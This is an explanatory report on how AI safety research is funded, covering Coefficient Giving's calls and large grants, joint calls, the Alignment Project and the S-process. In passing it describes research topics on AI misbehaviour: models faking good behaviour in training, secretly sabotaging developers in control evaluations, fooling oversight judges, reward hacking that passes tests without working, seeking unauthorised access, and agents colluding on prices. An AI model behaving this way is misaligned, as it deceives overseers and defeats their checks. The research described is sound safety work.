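Schmidt Sciences could move closer to DARPA's approach under the third aim, where it is "considering grouping projects together" to speed up experiments on oversight. For example, one team could develop a way for a weak judge to oversee a strong model while another trained models to fool that judge. If the staff chose both teams for this purpose and gave them the same models and test problems, they would be building a portfolio much as a DARPA manager does.

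## What a large targeted call for proposals does

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, opened a call for proposals in technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Schmidt Sciences' first round, announced the same month, was a quarter of that size. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), better AI models had made it easier to study safety by experiment. The staff concluded that the field now lacked money and people more than promising lines of research.

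### How the call worked

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) lists 21 research areas in five groups. Staff starred the eight they most wanted to fund and put a dagger beside three others, for which they would set a high bar. They were willing to fund ideas outside the list but gave priority to those on it.

| Group | Areas | Starred | A typical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | Can one team make a model break rules that another team has tried to enforce? |
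| Sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | When does a model fake good behaviour during training? |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | Can researchers catch harmful actions by looking inside a model? |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | How likely is a failure that is too rare to appear in tests? |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | What might work for AI far more capable than people? |

Open Philanthropy said that the list leaned towards subjects its own evaluators knew and was not a ranking of the most important problems. For example, one of the daggers marks the design of new kinds of AI model that people could understand more easily. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), a longer guide to the 21 areas, Open Philanthropy's staff write that this subject has attracted more interest than its practical prospects justify, and that they "may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals" from poor ones.

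Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest, and the staff aimed to reply within two weeks. Those who passed this stage submitted a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, a short video call was usually the only further step. In the first version of its call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy promised a decision roughly two months after the application. In a later version, the two months run from the full proposal, so the original timetable was probably too optimistic.

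Grants typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. The smaller ones could pay for computing power or queries to commercial models. Others covered a single project of six months to two years, a new professor's laboratory or the general costs of an existing non-profit. Open Philanthropy would also pay to start a research organisation, though it investigated such proposals more thoroughly. It had substantially more than $40 million available if enough good proposals arrived, so applicants competed less directly with one another than they would have for a fixed sum.

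### Turning a worry into an experiment

One of the starred areas concerns a model that behaves well in every test and then does something disastrous in a situation nobody tried. Ordinary testing can't rule this out. If a model passes a million random tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as three in a million, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a model handling a billion requests a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

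The guide narrows this worry to a question from a paper by Wu and Hilton. Given a model, a precisely defined range of inputs and a yes-or-no property of the output, how can a researcher estimate how often the output has that property when it is too rare for random sampling to find?

The staff preferred experiments in which researchers could still find the right answer by brute force. A researcher might, for instance, choose an output that a small model produces once in ten million random inputs. Running three billion inputs would produce it about 300 times, enough to measure the true rate. The researcher would then give each estimation method only 100,000 inputs, far too few to expect one occurrence, and compare its estimate with the true rate.

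One such method is importance sampling. The researcher generates inputs that are more likely to produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for that bias. This fails if nobody can find such inputs. The staff were keener on activation extrapolation, in which the researcher records numbers inside the model as it handles ordinary inputs and uses their variation to estimate how often they would reach values that produce the rare output. This might work for much rarer behaviour, but only if the pattern in ordinary cases also holds in extreme ones.

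A researcher could start on this within weeks and would know if a method failed. A success would be less conclusive, because nobody can precisely define the range of inputs a commercial model will receive, and a method that predicts a harmless output from a small model may not predict sabotage by a large one.

The guide sets firm conditions for some other areas. A control evaluation tests whether an AI system could secretly sabotage its developers despite their safeguards. Proposals for one had to include realistic tasks with an opportunity to cause harm, a team designing the safeguards and an opposing team directing the system's attacks. The staff also tried to avoid funding work that would happen anyway. For research on inputs that make models break their rules, they excluded simple mistakes, because they expected developers to fix those as models improved. For research on getting models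 to reason in plain language, they wanted projects that went beyond what companies already had a commercial reason to do.

### What an open call can do

A grantmaker who doesn't advertise can fund only people they already know or manage to find. The call invited applications from researchers who had "barely thought about" its topics, and even from people who weren't sure they would accept a grant. The offer to equip new laboratories could reach young academics still looking for a post, whom a foundation might easily miss.

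Some testimony suggests that this worked. In a comment on Mendel's *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025), a colleague says that Mendel funded dozens of projects by capable researchers, many of whom would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. But the comment covers all of Mendel's grants, not only those from the call, and it supports a recruitment drive, since the post is another version of the technical team member's recruiting post.

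People who never applied also learned from the call. Its guide gives example projects and further reading for most areas, and another commenter uses it to help newcomers think about which experiments they want to run. Each new reader costs the funder nothing extra. The call also referred researchers to other funders, including Schmidt Sciences, whose own call it recommended to anyone interested in rare misbehaviour.

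Open Philanthropy (2025) also described the call as partly an experiment to find out how many people wanted money for AI safety research, so it encouraged people to apply even if their project was not a perfect fit. It later reported "substantial interest" but gave no number.

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced its first 60 grantees. No funder's staff could have known all those applicants personally. The British figure can't replace the missing American one because the two calls asked for different things.

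### What it cost staff and applicants

The call required 21 written descriptions. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, advertises fellowships with the technical team in *Coefficient Giving*, which says that writing one section of a call usually takes a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. Staff then had to read the applications. Coefficient Giving's late-2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, says that the team had only three grantmakers and had to "aggressively triage" the proposals it received. With more staff, the team could have investigated more of the promising ones.

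Even so, a call takes far less staff time per dollar than creating a project and recruiting its founder, as Muehlhauser notes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*.

A call also burdens applicants, mostly by taking up their time. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, a separate call with a similar first stage, suggests spending no more than an hour on the first form and gives an estimate of two to six hours for a full proposal. If the British round had used those forms, its 800 applicants and 101 finalists would have spent about 1,200 hours in total, or 20 hours for each of the 60 grants. That is modest by the standards of academic funding. But most applicants rejected at the first stage of the governance call got no feedback, so they learned little from applying. Some applicants to the technical call were invited to revise their idea and try again.

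A funder can also change its plans after people have applied. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, the organisation said it was closing the fund behind the call. It still planned to evaluate the proposals but expected to support fewer projects than it had announced.

The drawback that is hardest to measure is that scientists write proposals to fit the call. As with Schmidt Sciences' agenda, they can relabel research they would have done anyway, and here the stars show them which areas to mention. The economist Kyle Myers has estimated that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change direction. Staff are unlikely to spot relabelled work in a 300-word summary, so they depend on the full proposal and later conversations.

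### Awards without a published total

Coefficient does not seem to have published the number of applications to the technical call, the number of grants it made or their combined value. The closest thing is a statement in the CEO's letter that the call "helped more than triple" the technical team's annual giving. The team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. It made over 200 grants in 2025, so the average grant that year was less than $800,000. But these figures cover everything the team funded, including general support for established organisations.

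If grants from the call totalled the planned $40 million, they account for a little over a third of the $111 million increase, though the total may have been much higher. According to Mendel, the team also tripled in size over roughly the same period, so the extra grantmakers may explain as much of the growth as the call does. The two effects are hard to separate, because the new staff investigated proposals that the call brought in, and the team could not have handled those proposals without them.

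Coefficient's public grant lists don't resolve this, because they probably omit many technical grants. Manifund counted 226 AI safety grants on the lists for 2025, including grants for governance and training. If more than 200 of those were technical, very few would be left for governance and training.

Some recipients have announced their own awards. The computer scientist Huan Sun won two grants through the call, according to a university notice reproduced by Granted AI, a site for finding grants. But when the AI Safety Fund awarded more than $5 million to 11 grantees, the Frontier Model Forum published their names and project titles. Without a similar list for Open Philanthropy's call, an outsider can't tell whether the money went mainly to the starred areas or whether the recipients were new to the field.

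The call's scientific results are just as unclear. Two-year projects that started in the second half of 2025 will run well into 2027, and no retrospective seems to have appeared. Mendel wrote in late 2025 that the team had tripled its grants without lowering their impact per dollar, but this was the team's own judgement, made when most of the projects had barely begun.

The call led Coefficient to change its approval process so that the technical team could move faster. By March 2026 other teams were considering something similar. This may have contributed to the single sign-off for typical grants that Coefficient announced later that year.

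### Which calls have closed

Coefficient Giving had hoped to accept applications to its AI governance call indefinitely, but closed it on 25 January 2026. Its closing notice said this would free staff to create new projects, and Muehlhauser, whose team closed the call, gave the same reason in May 2026. The notice also said that Coefficient Giving would probably open more governance calls in future.

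The technical call closed on 15 April 2025. The application form stayed open until 15 July for people whom staff had asked to revise their ideas, and for a few late applicants, who had to meet a high bar. By late 2025 the technical team hoped to update the call and reopen it, perhaps permanently, if it could hire enough grantmakers. It doesn't seem to have reopened the call by December 2026, though the possible tasks for a fellow in the MATS advertisement include writing sections of future calls.

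### How much direction remains after the award

A call for proposals has most of its influence before the money is paid. Its text affects who applies, and the staff then choose among the proposals and help reshape them. Mendel reports spending most of the working week trying to get better proposals, partly by steering applicants towards more ambitious or better-aimed plans.

The published terms mention no milestones, quarterly reviews or right to redirect a project. Individual agreements may contain such conditions, but three grantmakers could not have supervised more than 200 grants closely. Coefficient Giving said a bigger team could more often suggest changes to its largest grantees' research. Some of the restraint is deliberate. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, warns in his letter against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a foundation thinks it has all the answers and treats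 grantees almost like subcontractors.

The type of grant also affects how closely recipients follow the funder's interests. A non-profit with general support can move the money to another project when its priorities change. A researcher with a project grant must spend it on a narrower purpose, and has a reason to stay close to the funder's interests if another grant would help. A professor who has used a start-up grant to equip a laboratory may never need to ask the funder for more money.

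A project that began in mid-2025 could still be following a description from February 2025 in mid-2027, when AI models will have changed a great deal. A DARPA manager could alter the milestones or move uncommitted money elsewhere. Under a call like this one, changing course is mainly up to the researchers. A team that finds activation extrapolation doesn't work might drop it within weeks and try something better, or spend another eighteen months refining it. The funder may not find out which until the team applies for more money.

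## How funders create and steer AI safety projects themselves

A call for proposals brings in only ideas that people want to submit. Active grantmaking is meant to fill the remaining gaps. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) describes this work after two and a half years on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. Hazell wanted more people to become grantmakers, so the post focuses on successes, but it also explains the routine work.

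### From a gap to a new organisation

A grantmaker first needs to know who works on which problem, which groups do it well and what holds them back. They learn most of this by reading and by talking to researchers, founders and other funders. Coefficient has made grants for a decade, yet Hazell found that a week's shallow look at a neglected area could still turn up exciting opportunities.

The grantmaker then picks a gap. The gap may exist for a good reason, perhaps because researchers tried the work and gave up, or because an AI company already does it in private. People working in related areas are the most likely to know, so the grantmaker should ask them before going further.

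The next step is a short description of the project. Hazell published several in 2025 in *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on*. One is for an organisation that would look for AI agents misbehaving in real use. It could study anonymised records from AI companies, interview heavy users, or set up fake systems to see whether an agent tries to gain access it shouldn't have. Hazell says this evidence would be useful because worries about misbehaviour had long rested on theory and a few laboratory experiments. The founder might spend the first few months choosing one or two of these activities and talking to company staff. The description is only a few paragraphs long and leaves most of the design to the founder.

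Finding that founder is often harder. The grantmaker may pitch the idea to several people, many of whom already have good jobs. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, describes an awkward failure in which the grantmaker persuades someone to apply, realises while studying the application that the person is unsuitable, and has to say no.

The first grant can be small. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. The programme had no permanent full-time staff and only five fellows in its first cohort. It became MATS, which now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If the programme had failed, Coefficient would have lost little. But Coefficient chose this example knowing how it turned out, and the example would be more informative alongside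 the number of similar grants that failed.

During the grant, the grantmaker gives advice, suggests people to hire and makes introductions. When the money runs low, the funder can expand the project, renew it at the same size or let it end.

### How a $10,000 request became Theorem

Theorem is a start-up that works on formal software verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It grew out of the request for $10,000 of computing power that Mendel turned into a $1 million grant. Jason Gross asked for the computing power around the end of 2024 to run an experiment, and Rajashree Agrawal joined the conversations about larger plans. The grant funded the two of them to try to found something ambitious in formal verification.

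They eventually founded Theorem, the first formal verification company to enter the start-up programme Y Combinator. Theorem then raised money at one of the highest valuations in its batch.

Mendel hopes verification will help people defend software against attack and will reduce reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted. For example, a model might write a program that passes every test but fails on other inputs. A proof can cover all inputs, which makes this harder, though the specification can still be wrong.

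Gross and Agrawal say they would have been very unlikely to set such large goals without the grant. They know their own plans best, but they are hardly neutral about an early backer. The later investment shows that investors expect Theorem to make money, but it doesn't show that the company will make AI safer. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, a newer scheme, Coefficient warns founders that a company's revenue won't necessarily track the impact they care about.

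Gross already had an experiment under way, so Mendel did not have to find a gap or recruit a founder. Mendel instead made the plan a hundred times more expensive and much more ambitious. Public examples of projects that Coefficient's staff conceived and then gave to a founder are harder to find. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to describe.

### Tsimerman's institute

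Coefficient cites its $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman as an example of a fast decision, not of a project it conceived. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He co-founded the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with AI researchers and engineers.

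The institute's first full research semester starts in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The institute will run seminars and working groups, much like a university mathematics department. When speed matters, it will skip peer review and publish ideas as lecture notes or blog posts.

Coefficient approved the grant in 12 days, which was enough time to confirm a Fields medallist's mathematical ability. Whether 30 mathematicians can quickly do useful safety research is much less certain, but a longer investigation might not have settled that, and an initial grant is a reasonable way to find out. However, a fast decision leaves less time for questions such as independence. If Tsimerman keeps the OpenAI job, the institute may gain valuable access, but its scientific director will also work for a company whose models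 the institute may want to criticise.

### What Resolution's $160 million depends on

Resolution is a non-profit that does alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent the method of overseeing AI systems by having them debate. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Resolution started in June 2026 and announced Coefficient's grant the following month. Only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant.

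Coefficient Giving promised Resolution a base of $108 million, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The other $52 million, about a third of the total, depends on hiring success and computing needs.

These conditions protect Coefficient if Resolution can't recruit enough good researchers, a serious risk for any organisation growing this fast. They protect it much less if the research produces nothing useful. If Resolution hires well and needs more computers, it can presumably collect the extra money whatever its researchers have found. An ARPA manager would usually tie some of the payments to a technical result.

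A technical condition would be hard to write for Resolution, though, because it hopes to make progress towards alignment "or to find evidence and obstacles showing why alignment is hard". A milestone that rewarded only progress would discourage researchers from reporting negative results. Coefficient could instead have asked an outside panel to review the quality of the work before releasing the last payments, but Resolution's announcement doesn't mention such a review.

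The base also includes a small budget that Resolution can pass on to alignment researchers elsewhere and to services it shares with them. Resolution, though a grantee, will therefore make some funding decisions itself, in a subject its staff know better than most grantmakers do.

### Project Tailwind's search for founders

Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind* (2026) in September to start new projects on a larger scale. Its *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with industries that already have institutions to prevent or limit harm, such as incident investigators in aviation and independent auditors in finance. To find people who could build such institutions for AI, Coefficient is using talent scouts, pitch days and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder. It thinks many employees of the leading AI companies could have more impact by leaving to start a project.

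Coefficient Giving's *Build something important* lists the initiatives. Each has the endorsement of a grantmaker who has thought about the problem and wants to fund a solution. Some may already have people working on them, and existing teams can apply. Founders can also propose other ideas.

Coefficient offers three sizes of grant:

| Stage | Amount | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop the idea, build a team and test the approach |
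| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch and expand an organisation |
| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | Not stated | Start with an exceptional team, or expand one with a strong record |

Applicants who look promising send a proposal covering their record and plans, then pitch to staff at a short meeting. The strongest can skip the proposal. Coefficient aims to decide quickly after the meeting. It doesn't expect to answer every submission, and it automatically rejects any that its software flags as AI-written.

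A team can apply for the next stage whenever it is ready, even three months into a pre-seed grant. Each stage is a loose milestone because further funding depends on how the last one went, but Coefficient hasn't published what a team must achieve to move up.

Pre-seed money can also help founders learn that a new organisation isn't needed. Coefficient recommends that they talk to people already working on the problem, and says they may conclude they should start a team inside an existing group instead. Learning this is useful, and costs perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars. As of early December 2026, Coefficient does not seem to have named any founders funded through Tailwind.

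### Steering a project once it has money

Coefficient Giving mostly monitors its grants through phone calls and direct questions from a programme officer, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. A grantee that wants to make significant changes to its budget or activities has to raise them with that officer, and the two sides may then amend the agreement. ARPA-E's quarterly reviews, by contrast, let the programme director start such discussions.

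Coefficient makes little use of written reports from grantees. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which holds some of the money Coefficient recommends for grants, sometimes requires reports for legal reasons. Coefficient typically doesn't see them, doesn't consider them for renewals and advises grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. This spares researchers a lot of paperwork, but a project's progress may then be recorded mainly in a grantmaker's notes and memory.

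Hazell describes stronger ways to influence a project, most of them available before the grant starts. A grantmaker can ask an applicant to expand one part of the budget and cut another, change the length of the grant, or hire for a role the applicant hadn't considered. The grantmaker can also withhold the second half of the money until the project meets milestones. Withholding money this way would come close to ARPA practice, but Hazell gives no example of it, and Coefficient has not published how often it happens.

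Some of the steering at ARPA was informal too. According to *Grants Only Go So Far*, J. C. R. Licklider, who ran ARPA's computing office in the early 1960s, funded laboratories and kept them in touch with one another in pursuit of a fairly precise vision. Coefficient's grantmakers also introduce people and bring grantees together to discuss priorities. But Licklider and his successors coordinated work on different parts of one idea, connected personal computers. Coefficient's grantees mostly run separate organisations with their own plans, so there is less for a grantmaker to coordinate.

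### Few signs of stopped projects

There is hardly any public evidence that philanthropic managers stop AI safety projects partway through, or redirect them against the researchers' wishes. ARPA-E has published a count of the projects it ended early, but no AI safety funder has published an equivalent. Coefficient's guidance for grantees explains how to extend a grant and when to return unspent money, but doesn't say how Coefficient would end a grant early. Coefficient usually publishes a grant's purpose and its reasons for making it, but these don't show how the project went.

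Managers may well stop projects quietly, because a public verdict could badly damage a young researcher's career and a funder can decline to renew the grant instead. When a manager redirects a project, it is even harder for an outsider to see, because the researchers may present the new plan as their own.

The examples Coefficient Giving does publish are all of growth. Mendel urged Gross to think bigger, and other grantmakers encouraged Redwood Research and Epoch AI to propose larger plans. Epoch is now roughly tripling its capacity. In announcing these grants, Coefficient also said it would keep rejecting many proposals, even good ones, and that not every organisation should grow. But rejecting an application is much easier than ending a project whose staff have left other jobs to join it.

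Funders are also less likely to stop projects when they have plenty of money. A DARPA manager with a fixed budget can end a weak project to pay for a better one. A funder with more money than good projects seems to gain less by ending a weak one. But the weak project also occupies researchers who could be doing something more useful, which is a larger loss than the money.

### Separating ideas from the people who carry them out

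Kim thinks grantmaking combines three jobs that different people could do: working out what the field needs, turning that need into a project, and matching the project with a leader. An ordinary applicant must do all three, and the grantmaker must judge the results together. Kim suggests that large funders hire full-time strategists for the first job and publish detailed plans for others to carry out. The grantmaker would then only have to decide whether an applicant could do the work.

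The Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that argued for funding organisations, does something similar in its Launch Sequence. Anyone can pitch an idea in 200 to 400 words, even if they don't want to run the project. If IFP likes the idea, its staff help an author develop it into a plan of up to 2,000 words over 8 to 14 weeks. They then introduce the author to funders and help find someone to lead the project. An author receives $10,000 on publication, and someone who supplies only the idea can earn $1,000. The subjects extend well beyond AI safety, but include software agents that would monitor an untrusted AI model.

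IFP published the first 16 proposals in 2025. One inspired a billion-dollar programme at the US National Science Foundation, and another led to a philanthropic fund that will buy technical documents from biotechnology companies. Herbie Bradley, who proposed removing a common class of security flaws from widely used software, won grants to explore founding a non-profit to do it. Several other authors are still building what they proposed.

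These are good results for such a new effort, but they only partly support Kim's case. Bradley and the other builders are pursuing their own ideas, so nobody had to find a stranger to carry them out. IFP says it is especially interested in people who might lead the project they propose.

Atlas Computing, a non-profit led by Evan Miyazono, works full-time on finding neglected problems. It has published a list of organisations that people could create, with possible solutions and the skills each would need (Miyazono, 2025, *Atlas Computing updates*). Atlas wants to make it easy for a specialist to take one on. It is not yet clear how many have done so.

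A written plan may leave out much of what its author has learned from months on the problem, such as which parts are essential and which are guesses. This knowledge helps in choosing a leader, so under the ARPA model the manager who writes the plan also makes that choice. But managers usually let the teams propose their own solutions. An AI safety manager could likewise ask for a monitor that catches a certain kind of sabotage and then fund two or three rival designs. The researchers would still be working on their own ideas, towards a goal set by the manager.

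### Will a founder care about someone else's idea?

A founder recruited to carry out a funder's plan may give up when the work gets difficult or, worse, follow the plan long after it has stopped making sense because the funder seems to want it. Coefficient partly accepts this objection, writing in its list of initiatives that "the best founders will bring their own conviction". Hazell likewise told readers of the 2025 list to develop their own vision of how a project would help.

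Ambitious Impact, a charity incubator, provides some evidence that people can become committed to an idea they did not think of, at least when they chose it from a list and believe in the cause. Its researchers select promising ideas, mostly in global health and animal welfare, and it recruits founders to turn them into charities. Several of these charities have become established organisations.

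Someone trying to prevent an AI catastrophe gets much weaker signs of success than the founder of a health charity, who can often see within a year or two whether the charity is reaching people. Seeing this helps to keep the health founder going. The AI safety founder needs more conviction to continue, or to recognise that the project should change, and a pre-seed grant gives them time to develop it. The funder should probably worry if the founder has not questioned any part of the original plan by the end of the grant.

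### Advice that a grantee can't easily refuse

Hazell warns that a grantee can take a grantmaker's badly worded email more seriously than the grantmaker intended. A grantmaker might remark, for example, that a ten-person laboratory could be three times the size. The director may reasonably suspect that the next grant depends on growing, and start hiring. If the funder later loses interest, the director has to dismiss people hired because of what may have been a casual suggestion.

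ARPA managers interfere more than funders who give friendly advice, but in some ways their grantees have a clearer idea of what is required. The agreement sets out the milestones, so a team can tell which demands affect its payments. Friendly advice comes with no such terms, and a grantee with one main funder has nobody else to turn to if the relationship deteriorates.

The funder may also get worse information. One critic who had spoken to Coefficient's staff wrote in a comment on Mendel's post that most people who talk to the grantmakers are trying to get money for something specific, which makes it hard to discuss research openly. A grantee who thinks the funder's favourite project is a mistake has an obvious reason not to say so.

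Funders can reduce this pressure by putting every condition in the grant agreement and saying that other suggestions are optional. Longer grants also help. Epoch's renewal lasts three years, so its leaders can turn down advice without asking for money again a few months later. A second funder would probably help most, and Resolution plans to raise money from several sources once it has results to show. Coefficient is its only funder until then, but Resolution can still disagree with Coefficient because it has already been promised $108 million. Disagreeing is much harder for a team of two on a nine-month pre-seed grant.

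## How several funders pool money and divide decisions

A research group can disagree with one funder more safely if it has others. The funders then have to decide who chooses the projects and who pays for them, which they do in three main ways. In a joint call, partners agree on one call for proposals and on how to judge the applications. Donors to a managed fund let its staff choose the projects. In a matching process, each donor keeps control of its own money, and shared rules divide the cost of any project that several donors want to support.

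### One call from five funders

In summer 2026 five funders issued a joint funding call on the safety of large numbers of interacting AI agents, which are systems that act on someone's behalf. The funders were Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google's philanthropic arm Google.org, the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency modelled on DARPA. Agents that behave well individually may still cause harm together. For example, rival shops' pricing agents might learn to keep prices high without being told to collude.

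The partners offered awards of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million, for at most two years. The pool was about $10 million, according to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, enough for about ten of the largest awards. Applicants submitted full applications by 8 August, with no earlier short form to screen out weak ideas.

Technion university's copy of the call, *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), lists three papers that inspired it, each from a different partner. Google DeepMind's paper concerns very capable AI that emerges from a network of specialised agents rather than a single system. ARIA's paper argues for infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without a middleman. The Cooperative AI Foundation's paper covers collusion, conflict and new kinds of security flaws.

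The partners turned these concerns into four research topics:

- realistic environments for testing many agents at once;
- how networks of agents gain abilities, fail or become unstable;
- infrastructure such as identity and reputation systems;
- ways to oversee and control large populations of agents.

The partners expect work on the later topics to build on the earlier ones, because researchers can't easily compare results without good test environments. But one round of awards covers all four topics, so a team working on oversight may start before anyone has built the environment it needs. A DARPA manager could fund the test environments first and hold back the rest of the money. The partners do not seem to have announced any awards by early December 2026.

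### Sixteen partners in the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026 the total was £27 million and the project had sixteen backers, counting AISI. They include public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia, several investors, Schmidt Sciences, Renaissance Philanthropy, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.

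Among the partners, AISI did most of the work. It assessed every application and helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, according to its announcement, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026). Expert reviewers and a moderation board then judged the full proposals. The announcement doesn't mention the other partners having a vote, so they probably had much less say over individual grants than AISI did.

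The 60 projects range widely. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, including what a system should be built to forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which would make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces. LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is working on an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

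Grants ran from £50,000 to £1 million. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average was about £450,000, and at that average the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 of them. Because the call was joint, OpenAI and the other late partners could fund more projects from the same applications, which is much cheaper than running their own call.

Having several partners did not secure the project's future, though. In February AISI said that applications for another round would open in the summer, and a UK government statement also promised a second round. By August AISI had closed applications and written in *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to run other academic grant programmes. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist when the project began, now leads the research organisation Resolution. AISI does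 not seem to have explained the change of plan, so it isn't clear whether Irving's move had anything to do with it.

### Leaving the choice to a fund's staff

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. It raised about $30 million from several donors in its first three years and has roughly one full-time staff member. Its donors can choose whether to give again but, like donors to Renaissance Philanthropy's funds, they have no vote on individual grants. Of the pooled arrangements in AI safety, this one gives an individual manager the most freedom.

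Managed funds sometimes delegate grant decisions to another funder. The Tactical Opportunities Fund is one of the Alignment Project's sixteen partners, so some of its donors' money may have passed through two sets of decision-makers before it reached a researcher. Both may add useful expertise, but a donor who chose the fund for Zhang's judgement would then be relying on AISI's.

Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund is for donors who give more than $100,000. Longview's AI team, which had six grantmakers at the start of 2026, also supports policy advocacy and research on whether AI systems could be sentient. Longview sends its reports on the Frontier AI Fund to the fund's donors and doesn't publish them, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, a post about another Longview fund. Private reports let staff discuss sensitive grants frankly with the people who paid for them,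 but other donors and researchers can't learn from the reports or use them to check whether the grants worked.

The AI Safety Fund combines company and philanthropic money. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its backers include the four AI companies, Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

### Why donors wait for one another

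Donors who keep control of their own money face a problem that a managed fund avoids among its own contributors. Suppose a fund has $1.5 million for two projects, A and B. A project's marginal value is the good that its next dollar would do. The fund estimates that A's marginal value starts at 10 and falls steadily to 0 when A has $1 million, and that B's starts at 8 and falls steadily to 0 when B has $2 million.

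The fund should always give the next dollar to the project where it does more good. It therefore starts with A, and once A's marginal value has fallen to 8, it divides the money so that the two values stay equal. If *a* and *b* are the amounts each project receives, in millions of dollars, then:

10 − 10*a* = 8 − 4*b*, and *a* + *b* = 1.5

The solution is $0.571 million for A and $0.929 million for B.

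Now suppose another donor, who cares only about A, gives it $0.5 million before the fund decides. The two projects will have $2 million between them, so the second equation becomes *a* + *b* = 2. A ends with $0.714 million and B with $1.286 million. A is only $0.143 million better off, because the fund has cut its own grant to A by $0.357 million and given that money to B. B gets most of the increase because its marginal value falls more slowly, so it can absorb more before it becomes a worse use of money than A.

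The donor would do much better to wait. If the fund commits its money first and the donor then gives A $0.5 million, A has $1.071 million, slightly more than the fund thinks A can use. The fund would also rather go last, because it can then spend less on A and more on B. While each waits for the other, A may run out of money.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that tries to solve this problem, contrasts donors with investors. Investors want to be early because they get a larger share of the company for each dollar, whereas donors want to be late because someone else's gift leaves them more money for the things that only they care about.

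The displacement is harmless if the donor likes B as much as the fund does. It matters when donors disagree, as AI safety funders often do about which research is promising. It also gives applicants a reason to keep new gifts secret, because A's director loses most of the benefit of a gift if the fund hears about it in time.

### How the S-process works

Tallinn, who made his fortune as one of the engineers behind Skype, has financed the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since 2019. SFF divides its money using the S-process, short for "simulation process". Tallinn recruits evaluators, called recommenders, who each draw a marginal value curve for every application they assess. They set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. Software then calculates how each recommender would spend a given budget. *The Survival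 and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* describes this as simulating many ways in which a funder could delegate.

The recommenders discuss their evaluations, vote on which subjects most need discussion, and revise their curves until the last meeting ends. Funders draw their own curves for the recommenders. A funder might highly value giving one recommender the first million dollars, but prefer to give the next million to another. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, funders could also adjust the final amounts in at least one round.

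A project gets a grant if one recommender strongly favours it and a funder trusts that recommender with enough money, even if everyone else is unimpressed. Averaging reviewers' scores, as NIH does, would often reject the same project.

For much of its history, the S-process mainly let several judges decide how to distribute one donor's money. The 2025 round had twelve recommenders and one funder, Jaan Tallinn, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. Three of the named recommenders worked on a separate "fairness" track and two on a "freedom" track, so Tallinn was deliberately seeking different points of view.

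The method takes a lot of the evaluators' time. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the 2026 round had over 200 applications even after an initial filter. Recommenders are supposed to spend about 30 hours on a round, or nine minutes per application if divided equally. Mowshowitz has consistently spent longer, sometimes several times as long, and says the process "was clearly breaking down". SFF asks recommenders only to familiarise themselves with every application, not evaluate them all, but even that takes up much of the 30 hours when there are 200 applications.

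### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, opened the S-process to other donors in July 2026. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that donors can rank projects themselves or rely on evaluators. When several donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving in the round.

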